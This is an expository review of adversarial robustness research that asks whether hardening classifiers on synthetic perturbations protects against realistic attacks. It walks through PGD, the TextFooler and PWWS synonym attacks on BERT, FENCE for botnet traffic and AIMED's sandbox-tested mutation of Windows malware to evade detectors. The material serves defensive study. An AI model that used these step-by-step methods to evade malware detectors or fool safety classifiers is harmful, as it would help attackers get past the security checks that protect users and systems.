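# Does robustness to synthetic perturbations carry over to realistic attacks?

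## Adversarial training, feature space and realistic attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a film review in which an attack changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy". A reader still takes the review as negative, but a classifier may now label it positive. Image classifiers can also be fooled, often by changes too small to see. Malware detectors may label a malicious program harmless after an attacker has padded or rearranged it.

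The usual defence against adversarial examples is to add them to the training data with their correct labels. Researchers call this kind of training hardening. It needs a great many examples, and the quickest ones to make are often useless to an attacker. They might be lists of numbers that describe no working program, or sentences full of odd misspellings. Such changes are synthetic perturbations, computed without ensuring that a real attacker could make them or would use them. A realistic attack has to produce a valid object that keeps its meaning or function and that the attacker could submit, which can take thousands of times longer. An attacker may need only one that works, but a defender needs thousands to train on, so it matters a good deal whether training on synthetic perturbations also protects against realistic attacks.

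### The training objective

A classifier receives its input as a vector $x$, a list of numbers, and turns it into a predicted label by means of adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the prediction misses the correct label $y$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

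$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \quad \text{with } W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $W$ is the worst loss that the attacker can cause on a single example. The perturbation $\delta$ is a vector of changes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is taken over $\mathcal{S}$, while $y$ stays at the correct label. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages $W$ over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training minimizes that average over the model's parameters. For images, Mądry and colleagues let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget. This limit stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the same picture.

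Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each slope, so every number moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside. After several rounds, training updates $\theta$ on the perturbed input, then computes new perturbations against the updated model for the next batch. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same images and found that the runs ended at very similar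 losses. They took this as evidence that PGD raises the loss nearly as much as any gradient-based attack can.

If the loss is small for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack that stays inside $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it applies only inside $\mathcal{S}$, and a malware author who rewrites half a file has no reason to stay there.

Strictly speaking, adversarial training means this continuous procedure, with new examples computed against the current model throughout training. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish it from two ways of hardening a model that take less computation. In adversarial retraining, the defender runs an attack over the training set once, then retrains the model on the original data plus the resulting examples. This works even for models that have no usable gradient, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees),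 but the added examples are computed against the old model and are not updated as the new one trains. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with some ordinary passes through the data, then makes further passes on adversarial examples only. Its main purpose is to save computation, since full adversarial training takes on average 8 to 10 times as much as normal training.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Some authors retrain repeatedly, each time attacking the new model and adding the successful evasions to the training data, until they find no new ones. They may call this adversarial training too.

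### From real objects to vectors and back

A malware detector usually receives a vector of features extracted from a program, such as its file size or the system functions it imports, rather than the program itself. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this extraction as a function $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the problem space of real objects and $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature space of vectors.

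Converting a file to a feature vector is easy, but converting a vector back to a file is usually impossible, partly because many files can share one vector and partly because many vectors match no file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example from PDF malware. Adding a harmless object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a vector that records the new object and a smaller file size, with nothing else changed, may match no PDF that anyone could build.

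Software poses a further difficulty because its features are extracted by parsing and counting, which is not differentiable. The attacker cannot use gradients to work back from the feature vector to the file, and has to search by trying edits. An edit that changes the intended feature also tends to change others. For instance, to insert a call to a system function, the attacker must supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. These additions also appear in the vector, as what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker generally cannot work them out in advance.

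Text falls in between. A language model represents each word or token by a vector, its embedding, and gradients can be computed with respect to embeddings. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato et al., 2016) perturbed embeddings because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. But a slightly shifted embedding normally corresponds to no word, so nobody can type it. Images mostly avoid this problem because the network takes the pixels themselves as input, and a perturbed vector is already an image once its values are whole numbers in the permitted range.

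### Three types of attack

Dyrmishi and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker edits and which rules the result must obey. Let $H$ be the classifier, $x_0$ the original vector, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $t$ the label the attacker wants and $D$ a measure of distance. An unconstrained feature-space attack looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\text{minimize } D(x_0, \hat{x}) \quad \text{such that } H(\hat{x}) = t$$

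Plain PGD belongs to this type because, like the formula, it allows every feature to change. The formula searches for the smallest change that achieves a fixed goal, while PGD searches for the most harmful change of a fixed size.

A constrained feature-space attack adds one requirement, that the new vector lie in the set $X_\Omega$ of vectors that satisfy the known rules $\Omega$ of the domain:

$$\text{minimize } D(x_0, \hat{x}) \quad \text{such that } H(\hat{x}) = t \text{ and } \hat{x} \in X_\Omega$$

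Network traffic shows why the rules are needed. Suppose a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) receives the total bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the product of the other two. Take traffic with 10 connections of 500 bytes each, 5,000 bytes in all, and a gradient step that lowers the total by a tenth and raises the other two by a tenth. The result is 4,500 bytes, 11 connections and 550 bytes per connection. But 11 connections of 550 bytes make 6,050 bytes, so no attacker can send traffic with these three numbers.

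Moving all three in the same direction does not help, because the total becomes 5,500 and the product is still 6,050. The gradient has a separate slope for each feature and contains no information about the multiplication that relates them. Valid triples form a surface in three-dimensional space, and an unconstrained step almost always leaves it. The projection in PGD does not correct this, because it limits only the distance from the original.

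*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), a framework for attacks in domains where features depend on one another, uses the gradient to change one feature, then recomputes those that depend on it. For example, if the attack changes total bytes to 5,500 while keeping the number of connections at 10, it sets bytes per connection to 550 so that the features remain consistent. The attacker can only add traffic, so that the malicious activity continues undisturbed, and therefore cannot follow a gradient that favours fewer bytes.

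A problem-space attack edits the object $z$ itself, through a sequence $T$ of transformations from the set $\mathcal{T}$ available to the attacker:

$$\text{minimize } |T| \text{ over } T \in \mathcal{T} \quad \text{such that } H(\varphi(T(z))) = t \text{ and } T(z) \models \gamma$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of transformations, and the last condition means that the edited object satisfies the requirements $\gamma$. Pierazzi and colleagues group these requirements under four headings:

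- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the edits. Someone without a program's source code may be able to add material to it but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics: malware must still do its damage. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice both versions have to pass the same set of tests.
- Plausibility: the object should look normal to a person who inspects it.
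- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive whatever happens before the model sees the input, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues adopt a similar list of requirements. The new sentence should preserve the original's meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level and not arouse suspicion. For example, a synonym from Shakespeare's English would look suspicious in a modern academic paper.

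Distance matters much less here than it does in PGD. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, a large change that doesn't affect the malware, while deleting a single JavaScript tag may break it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) add in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that nobody looks at the binary content of a malicious file, so a heavily altered one is about as useful to the attacker as the original.

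An attack's type does not determine whether it is realistic. A constrained feature-space attack is realistic only if its rules capture everything that matters in the domain, and incomplete rules still allow impossible vectors. Editing real text does not guarantee a realistic attack either. DeepWordBug changes single characters and produces phrases such as "pKorly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues classify its output as unrealistic because an ordinary spelling checker catches most of it.

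The term "feature-space attack" has two meanings. In the security papers, it means an attack that edits the feature vector directly. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) use it for an attack that passes an image through the first layers of a network, changes the statistics there that carry style, such as vivid colours or sharp outlines, and uses a trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. The "features" are meaningful properties of the picture, and the output is an ordinary picture that anyone could upload. Synonym substitution, which replaces chosen words with words of similar meaning until the model's answer changes, fits this second sense because it alters word choice and leaves a readable sentence. However, Pierazzi and colleagues list word swaps among problem-space attacks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues do the same with TextFooler, a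 widely used synonym attack. The disagreement is only about terminology. The security sense is the useful one for studying robustness against real attackers, because it classifies attacks by whether they produce a real object.

### How to test for transfer

Hardening a model on synthetic examples could in principle protect it against realistic attacks. Every realistic attack produces a feature vector, and Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. A model that resisted every vector those constraints permit would therefore resist the realistic attacks too. In practice, hardening covers only the perturbations that one particular search finds within some budget. Realistic attacks may fall outside that set, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

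Tong and colleagues harden one copy of a model against the synthetic attack and another against the realistic attack, then run the realistic attack on both. If the first copy resists it about as well as the second, the synthetic attack is a good proxy for the realistic one. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the same design and harden both copies on the same number of examples, so that a difference cannot come from one copy having seen more.

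Robust accuracy, the usual score, is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack achieves its goal. The two add up to 100% if the model classified every input correctly before the attack and any wrong answer counts as success. Often they do not, because some studies attack only inputs that the model originally got right and others attack the whole test set. Either score should be reported with accuracy on unaltered inputs, since a detector that called every file malicious would catch all disguised malware but also flag every harmless file.

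The comparison also needs a third copy of the model that has not been hardened. A robust accuracy of 75% after synthetic hardening would show no improvement if the model scored 75% before. This could happen, since the unhardened malware detector in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study already caught about three quarters of the realistically altered files.

The experimenter must then compute a new attack against each copy. Reusing adversarial examples built against the original model can make a copy look far more robust than it is, as Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They trained the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews, attacked it with TextFooler and kept the resulting examples, on which the model scored under 6%. They then retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed. The retrained model scored about 45% on the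 old examples, an apparent gain of some 40 percentage points, but only about 3% when they ran TextFooler against it.

Running a standard attack afresh against a defence is only the minimum test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call for an adaptive attack, which the evaluator builds with full knowledge of the finished defence and revises if the defence changes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks need careful tuning to each defence and cannot be automated. High robust accuracy against one attack program may therefore mean only that the program missed adversarial examples that exist.

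The model hardened on realistic examples also has an advantage in this design, because it trains on the same attack used to test it. It may have learned to resist only that attack. Tong and colleagues therefore run a second experiment, testing each hardened model against several different realistic attacks.

Comparisons between domains need even more care. *From Testing to Defenses*, a later plain-language account of the Dyrmishi study, notes that each domain had one model architecture, one hardening strategy and one feature representation. The study used adversarial fine-tuning for the text classifier, adversarial training for the botnet detector, and retraining on a fixed set for the malware detector, a random forest. If synthetic examples help in one domain and fail in another, the hardening procedure or the model may be responsible, as well as the domain.

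## How realistic attacks are made, how valid they are and what they cost

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a synonym attack designed for an attacker who can submit texts to a model and see its confidence in each label but can't look inside the model. TextFooler therefore uses many queries instead of gradients.

### Synonym attacks on text

One of their examples starts from a one-line film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The correct label is negative. To get the answer "positive", TextFooler goes through these steps:

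1. It deletes one word at a time and has the model score what is left. The more the score for "negative" drops, the more important the word. Function words such as "the" come off the list, because replacing them would wreck the grammar.
2. Starting with the most important word, it fetches up to 50 candidate synonyms. These are the nearest words in a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each candidate needs a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word (1 would mean that the two vectors point the same way).
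3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining one into the review and compares the new sentence with the old, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector. Candidates that move the sentence too far also go.
4. It queries the model with each surviving version. If any version flips the label, the attack stops and returns the one closest to the original in meaning. If none does, TextFooler keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence and moves on to the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

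The altered review differs from the original in three of its twelve words. The situations become "impossibly engineered circumstances" and the characters are "fully" estranged from reality, but the review is still negative.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews averaging 20 words, while changing about one word in six. The ranking in the first step accounts for most of this drop. When Jin and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The sentence check matters more for quality. In the phrase "very expressive", describing some animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective", also an adjective, when the check was on and with the noun "diction" when it was off, though a reviewer would probably write neither.

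PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) is the other synonym attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues treat as realistic. It takes its candidate synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words by meaning (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*). PWWS plans all its replacements before making any. For each word, it finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then weights that drop by how much the model relies on the original word, measured by blanking the word out. It then replaces words in order of weighted drop, largest first, until the label flips. It doesn't filter synonyms by part of speech or check sentence similarity.

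PWWS can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, choosing a name that is common in texts with other labels. This risks changing the text's meaning. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a reviewer gives a film 1/10, and the attack changes the classifier's answer from negative to positive by replacing a number in that score with 7.

### Searching over malware files and traffic features

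AIMED attacks detectors of Windows malware with a genetic algorithm, a search that makes new candidates from the best earlier ones. It starts with copies of a malicious file, each with random edits, such as extra bytes after the end of the file. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that it still works, and sends the working ones to the detector. Variants score higher if they work, evade detection and have the right degree of similarity to the original. AIMED then builds the next generation from the two best variants, adds more random edits, and repeats the cycle until enough variants evade the detector or the search reaches its limit. Dyrmishi and colleagues allowed ten edits per file because more edits break more files.

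The search has no gradients to guide it, so most of the variants it tries are useless. It can detect that an edit has broken the program only by running the program.

FENCE can use gradients because it works on feature vectors and converts the result back to traffic at the end. Chernikova and Oprea group features that depend on one another into families, each with one representative. In every round, the attack picks the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the representative first and then the rest to match. If the new vector is too far from the original, the attack halves the step and tries again. For a feature with no dependants, it takes an ordinary gradient step.

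FENCE supports fairly elaborate rules, including fixed ranges, ratios between features, weighted sums that must stay constant, and relations between statistics, such as a minimum that can't exceed the average. Chernikova and Oprea report that inserting 12 network connections can be enough to change a verdict from "malicious" to "benign". Dyrmishi and colleagues checked FENCE and PGD examples against a separately written set of rules for botnet data, and found that all of the FENCE examples satisfied the rules and none of the PGD examples did.

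### Run times

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long each attack in their study took to produce one example. The synthetic examples came from PGD, DeepWordBug (which edits characters) and MoEvA2, which runs a genetic search over feature vectors under written constraints but doesn't build a file.

| Task | Attack | Seconds per example | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | 1 |
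| Text | PWWS (realistic) | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (realistic) | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (realistic) | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | 18,000 |
| Windows malware | AIMED (realistic) | 45.3 | 22,650 |

For text and traffic, realistic attacks take less than ten times as long as synthetic ones. For malware, AIMED takes 22,650 times as long as PGD, but realism may not be the main reason. MoEvA2 runs no sandbox and edits no file, yet it takes 36 seconds, about four fifths of AIMED's time. Like AIMED, it searches without gradients. PGD could follow a gradient only because its examples came from a neural network trained on the same data as the random-forest detector. Most of the malware gap is therefore probably due to AIMED evolving candidates without a gradient to guide it.

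The table may also flatter realistic attacks in general. Where several were available for a domain, Dyrmishi and colleagues tended to choose the fastest.

### A cost model

The computing time for a set of adversarial examples is roughly

$$T = N \times q \times (t_{\text{query}} + t_{\text{check}})$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $q$ the number of queries per example, $t_{\text{query}}$ the time the model takes to answer and $t_{\text{check}}$ the time needed to check that a candidate is valid. For PGD, $q$ is the number of gradient steps and there is no validity check. For TextFooler, $t_{\text{check}}$ covers the sentence encoder, and for AIMED it covers a run in the sandbox. The measured seconds per example already combine everything except $N$.

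Making 6,000 malware examples would take about 75 hours with AIMED, at 45.3 seconds each, compared with 12 seconds in total with PGD. The 75 hours are an extrapolation, because Dyrmishi and colleagues made only 1,500 examples with AIMED (about 19 hours' worth) and used the faster attacks for the larger set. They also say that AIMED takes one to two minutes per file, which would raise the total for 6,000 examples to between 100 and 200 hours.

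Even 200 hours is not much for a security company, which can run many sandboxes in parallel. A defender could therefore build one fixed set of AIMED examples and retrain on it. Strict adversarial training would take much longer because it needs new examples throughout training. Ten passes over the same 6,000 files would take about 755 hours at the measured rate, and a commercial detector trains on far more files.

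For text, the number of queries $q$ grows with length. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues' TextFooler needed 166 queries per text for film reviews averaging 20 words, 1,134 for reviews averaging 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885 words. It needed 357 per text on AG News, a standard set of short news items sorted into four topics. One pass over the 120,000 AG News training texts would therefore take about 43 million queries. At 0.7 seconds per text, that is 23 hours, compared with 5 hours for DeepWordBug.

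The formula leaves out the work of building the attack, which a defender has to do once for each domain. Standard libraries include PGD, but FENCE requires someone to define the attack's objective, the feature families, the update rule for each family and the conversion back to raw data.

MoEvA2 needs the constraints written as formulas, which usually takes a domain expert. For example, the malware features include a yes-or-no entry for each imported system function and a separate count of all imports, so the entries can't add up to more than the count. Dyrmishi and colleagues derived these rules from Microsoft's description of the file format and from example files. They note that dataset documentation often leaves constraints out, and with 24,222 features, it is hard to know when the list of rules is complete. Every MoEvA2 example satisfied the rules they had written, but they still classed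 the attack as unrealistic because nothing guarantees that a matching file exists.

AIMED avoids the formulas by editing real files, but it needs a secure sandbox because it runs live malware that could infect the research machines.

### Faster synonym attacks for training

The obvious way to cut the cost of text attacks is to reduce $q$. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, do this by estimating the effect of each synonym instead of querying the model about it. Let $w$ be the embedding of a word in the text and $\hat{w}$ the embedding of a candidate synonym. Their method, FGPM, gives the candidate the score

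$$(\hat{w} - w)\cdot\nabla_{w} L(\theta, x, y)$$

The product of the gradient and the change in the embedding estimates how much a word swap would raise the loss. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the words, so scoring each candidate swap then takes only a multiplication. FGPM makes the highest-scoring swap in the text, computes new gradients and repeats until the model's predicted label changes. The attack counts as successful only if it has changed fewer than a quarter of the words.

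FGPM took 8 seconds to attack a convolutional network on 200 AG News texts, while PWWS took 122. Both reduced the network's accuracy to 37.5%. A genetic synonym attack reduced it to 30.0%, but took 965 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that FGPM is about 20 times faster than the next fastest attack, averaged over three datasets and three networks. At 8 seconds per 200 texts, attacking all 120,000 training texts once would take 80 minutes, which makes it practical to generate new examples throughout training.

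The factor of 20 is only a rough guide, because such timings depend heavily on the software and the model. Against a recurrent network, PWWS took 28,203 seconds for the same 200 texts, or 141 seconds each. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.57 seconds for PWWS, using different code and a different model.

FGPM's speed has drawbacks. The attacker needs access to the model's gradients, which a defender hardening their own model already has. The score is also a linear estimate, which works well for small changes but can be inaccurate for the larger change of replacing a word. FGPM also drops two of TextFooler's safeguards. It accepts any word within a fixed distance in the adjusted embeddings, without checking the word's part of speech or its effect on the sentence.

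A2T (Yoo and Qi, 2021) is another synonym attack meant for use in training. Chiang and Lee (2022) note in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that A2T keeps a sentence check but uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Perturbing embeddings directly takes even less compute because it involves no search for words.

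Other attacks use a language model to propose the substitutes. BERT-Attack and CLARE use a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, and CLARE hides the original word first. BAE uses the same kind of model. The substitutes tend to fit the grammar of the sentence, but a gap-filling model isn't trained to preserve meaning. For example, both "good" and "terrible" fit in "the film was ___".

### Are the substitutes really synonyms?

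Chiang and Lee checked substitutions against WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word has a different sense, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". The PWWS attack pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may well produce "I highly urge it".

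One study examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, which replaced 26,600 words. An automatic tool identified the sense of each original word. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense, while 75.4% matched a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually break the grammar.

To examine attacks that don't use WordNet, they took words that TextFooler had changed and fetched 30 candidate replacements for each from three sources. Of the 30 from TextFooler's embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, about one was a synonym in a wrong sense, 1.5 were other forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 or so were none of these. Using BERT to fill the gap left by the word gave an average of only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, and sometimes an antonym.

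These counts are a severe test. WordNet misses many acceptable substitutes, the tool that assigns senses makes mistakes, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the 27 unclassified words. The lists also show what TextFooler has to choose from before it filters, not what it finally uses. But the filters turn out to be weak as well:

- Similarity between word embeddings is good at rejecting antonyms and random words. It can barely tell a right-sense synonym from a wrong-sense one, scoring 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
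- The Universal Sentence Encoder hardly reacts to a few changed words. When they replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, the similarity score stayed above roughly 0.80. Attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as well as synonyms.
- LanguageTool, a grammar checker used in a stricter version of TextFooler, misses most wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 correct sentences and spoiled 4.37 verbs in each, on average. The tool reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

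Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the outputs of their two text attacks, DeepWordBug and TextFooler, through a LanguageTool proofreading service. It filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. This is weak evidence that TextFooler is realistic, because passing the check shows little more than that its words are spelled correctly.

### What readers make of altered texts

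The designers of synonym attacks usually run a small human study, and the results are usually favourable. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers per task judge 100 altered film reviews, and the labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time. Ren and colleagues had six crowd workers classify long film reviews, and their accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 93% on versions that PWWS had altered to fool one network. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) reports that crowd workers classified altered and original texts about equally well and rated their writing quality similarly.

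Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey. They showed 378 people more than 3,000 texts, which included original reviews and texts produced by nine attacks. Participants first saw each text without its counterpart, labelled it positive or negative, and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The table shows results for five of the attacks and for unaltered reviews.

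| Text | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled | Suspected of alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | none | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label and suspected that 60.3% had been altered. For BAE and CLARE, participants' labels were not much more accurate than chance. These attacks often fool the classifier by changing the review's meaning.

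TextFooler preserves labels well. Its 85.9% is not significantly below the figure for unaltered reviews, even though its embeddings offer few true synonyms. This is probably because a review full of wrong-sense words can be hard to follow but still obviously negative. Consistent with this, participants gave TextFooler only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving the original's meaning.

In other tasks, changing a word can more easily change the correct label. Jin and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but if the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the sentence no longer follows. The correct label has changed, so the result isn't an adversarial example.

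The suspicion figures call for more caution than the labels. Participants knew that some texts had been altered and were looking for signs of it, unlike ordinary readers of reviews. The survey also sampled evenly across amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. Heavily altered texts aroused more suspicion, so an attack that normally changes fewer words would be harder to spot. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words.

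How much it matters that a text looks suspicious depends on the target. A phishing email has to persuade its reader, and awkward wording may give it away. If no person reads the text, only the model's answer counts. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore don't dismiss the attacks, but ask researchers to state which system they have in mind and choose criteria that suit it.

### What invalid examples do to the results

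An invalid example makes a model look less robust than it is. Suppose an attack turns a negative review into one that readers would call positive, and the classifier labels it positive. The evaluation counts this as a successful attack, although the classifier was right.

Let $A$ be the accuracy before the attack, $R$ the measured robust accuracy over the whole test set, and $v$ the share of successful attacks that are valid. If only valid attacks count, robust accuracy becomes

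$$R' = A - v\,(A - R)$$

For BERT under TextFooler, $A$ was 86.0% and $R$ was 11.5%. The survey, which used attacks on a smaller model, gives a rough estimate of $v$. Dividing the rate for altered texts by the rate for unaltered ones allows for readers' ordinary mistakes. If validity means only that readers still give the correct label, $v$ is 85.9/88.8, or 0.97, and robust accuracy rises to just 14%. If it means that readers take the text for human writing, $v$ is 38.5/78.6, or 0.49, and robust accuracy is about 50%. Which figure applies depends on whether the attacker needs the text to pass as human writing.

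Both corrected figures are probably too high, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. If a stricter check had rejected that version, the attack could have kept searching and might have found a valid one. A fair test would build the stricter check into the attack instead of discarding invalid examples afterwards.

Invalid examples also harm training, because hardening gives every altered text its original label. If the attack has changed a review's meaning from negative to positive, the model learns from a wrong label. Readers mislabelled about a quarter of PWWS texts, compared with a ninth of unaltered ones, so wrong labels could affect a noticeable share of the training data.

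Ill-fitting substitutions can also distort the comparison between synthetic and realistic hardening. A model hardened with TextFooler may learn to give less weight to the ill-fitting words that TextFooler tends to insert. It will then do well when TextFooler attacks it again, and the advantage of hardening with realistic examples will look larger than it would against a person who chose synonyms carefully. Testing with PWWS as well only partly fixes this, because PWWS takes its words from a different source but also picks most of them in the wrong sense.

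## Theory and image experiments on transfer between kinds of perturbation

A model trained to resist synthetic perturbations is guaranteed to resist realistic attacks if the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes covered in training includes every change a real attacker can make, and if the model gives the correct label under every change in $\mathcal{S}$. This holds even if $\mathcal{S}$ also includes unrealistic changes, such as those that produce vectors matching no sentence or file.

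In practice, $\mathcal{S}$ is often too small to contain the realistic attacks. Even when it contains them, training may leave the model vulnerable to some of the changes in $\mathcal{S}$.

### Too small a set, and the price of a larger one

Suppose a model represents a word by the vector (1, 0) and classifies it by the score $x - y$, where a positive score means a favourable review. The word scores 1. A change of length 0.3 can lower the score by at most $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42, so no such change can flip the label. But a synonym at (0.4, 0.5) is about 0.78 away from the original word, well beyond 0.3, and its score of −0.1 flips the label.

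Training on every change of length up to 0.78 would cover a circle that contains the synonym but extends equally far in all directions. If a word with the opposite meaning lies at (0.4, −0.5), it is exactly as far from the original as the synonym is, so any circle around the original that contains one contains both. A model that kept the same label throughout the circle would misclassify the opposite word.

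The score $x + y$ would work for all three words, giving the original 1, the synonym 0.9 and the opposite word −0.1. To steer a model towards such a score, training has to cover a region that includes the synonym but excludes the opposite word, and no circle around the original does both.

### Gaps within the set

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a clear example of training that failed against the same kinds of perturbation it used. They used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and three kinds of perturbation budget. The $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to any single pixel, as in Mądry and colleagues' training. The $L_2$ budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change, and the $L_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. For each training image, they ran an attack of each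 kind and trained on the result with the highest loss.

The finished network classified 75.7% of images correctly under a PGD attack within the $L_2$ budget. With two other $L_2$ attacks added, one of which uses no gradients, the network withstood all three on 56.0% of images, although it had trained on $L_2$ changes of this size.

The explanation is that the first layer had learned to respond strongly only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in a digit image are 0, and an $L_\infty$ attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so it could not push them over the threshold. An $L_2$ attack could, because it could concentrate its whole budget on a few pixels. But the strong response has a gradient of zero below the threshold, so the gradient did not show which pixels to brighten, and the adversarial examples that remained after training were hard for PGD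 to find.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The effect was even stronger in a network trained only on $L_\infty$ changes, which scored 78.1% against $L_2$ attacks by PGD but 14.0% against the gradient-free attack. Anyone who tested that network only with PGD would have wrongly concluded that its robustness transferred very well from $L_\infty$ to $L_2$.

### Sets built from synonyms

For text, a defender can build the set from word substitutions. Yang, Wang and He (2022) describe the usual definition in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. A word's synonym set contains at most eight of its nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in adjusted embeddings like those TextFooler uses. The attacker may replace each word in a text with any word in its synonym set.

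Word substitution can produce far too many variants of a text to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted the variants of film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset, and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. *SAFER* (2020) notes that the number of candidate sentences grows exponentially with the number of words the attacker may replace.

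Jia and colleagues found that giving all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them changes nothing, destroys too much information. If words linked by a chain of neighbours count as equivalent, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fall into a single class, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

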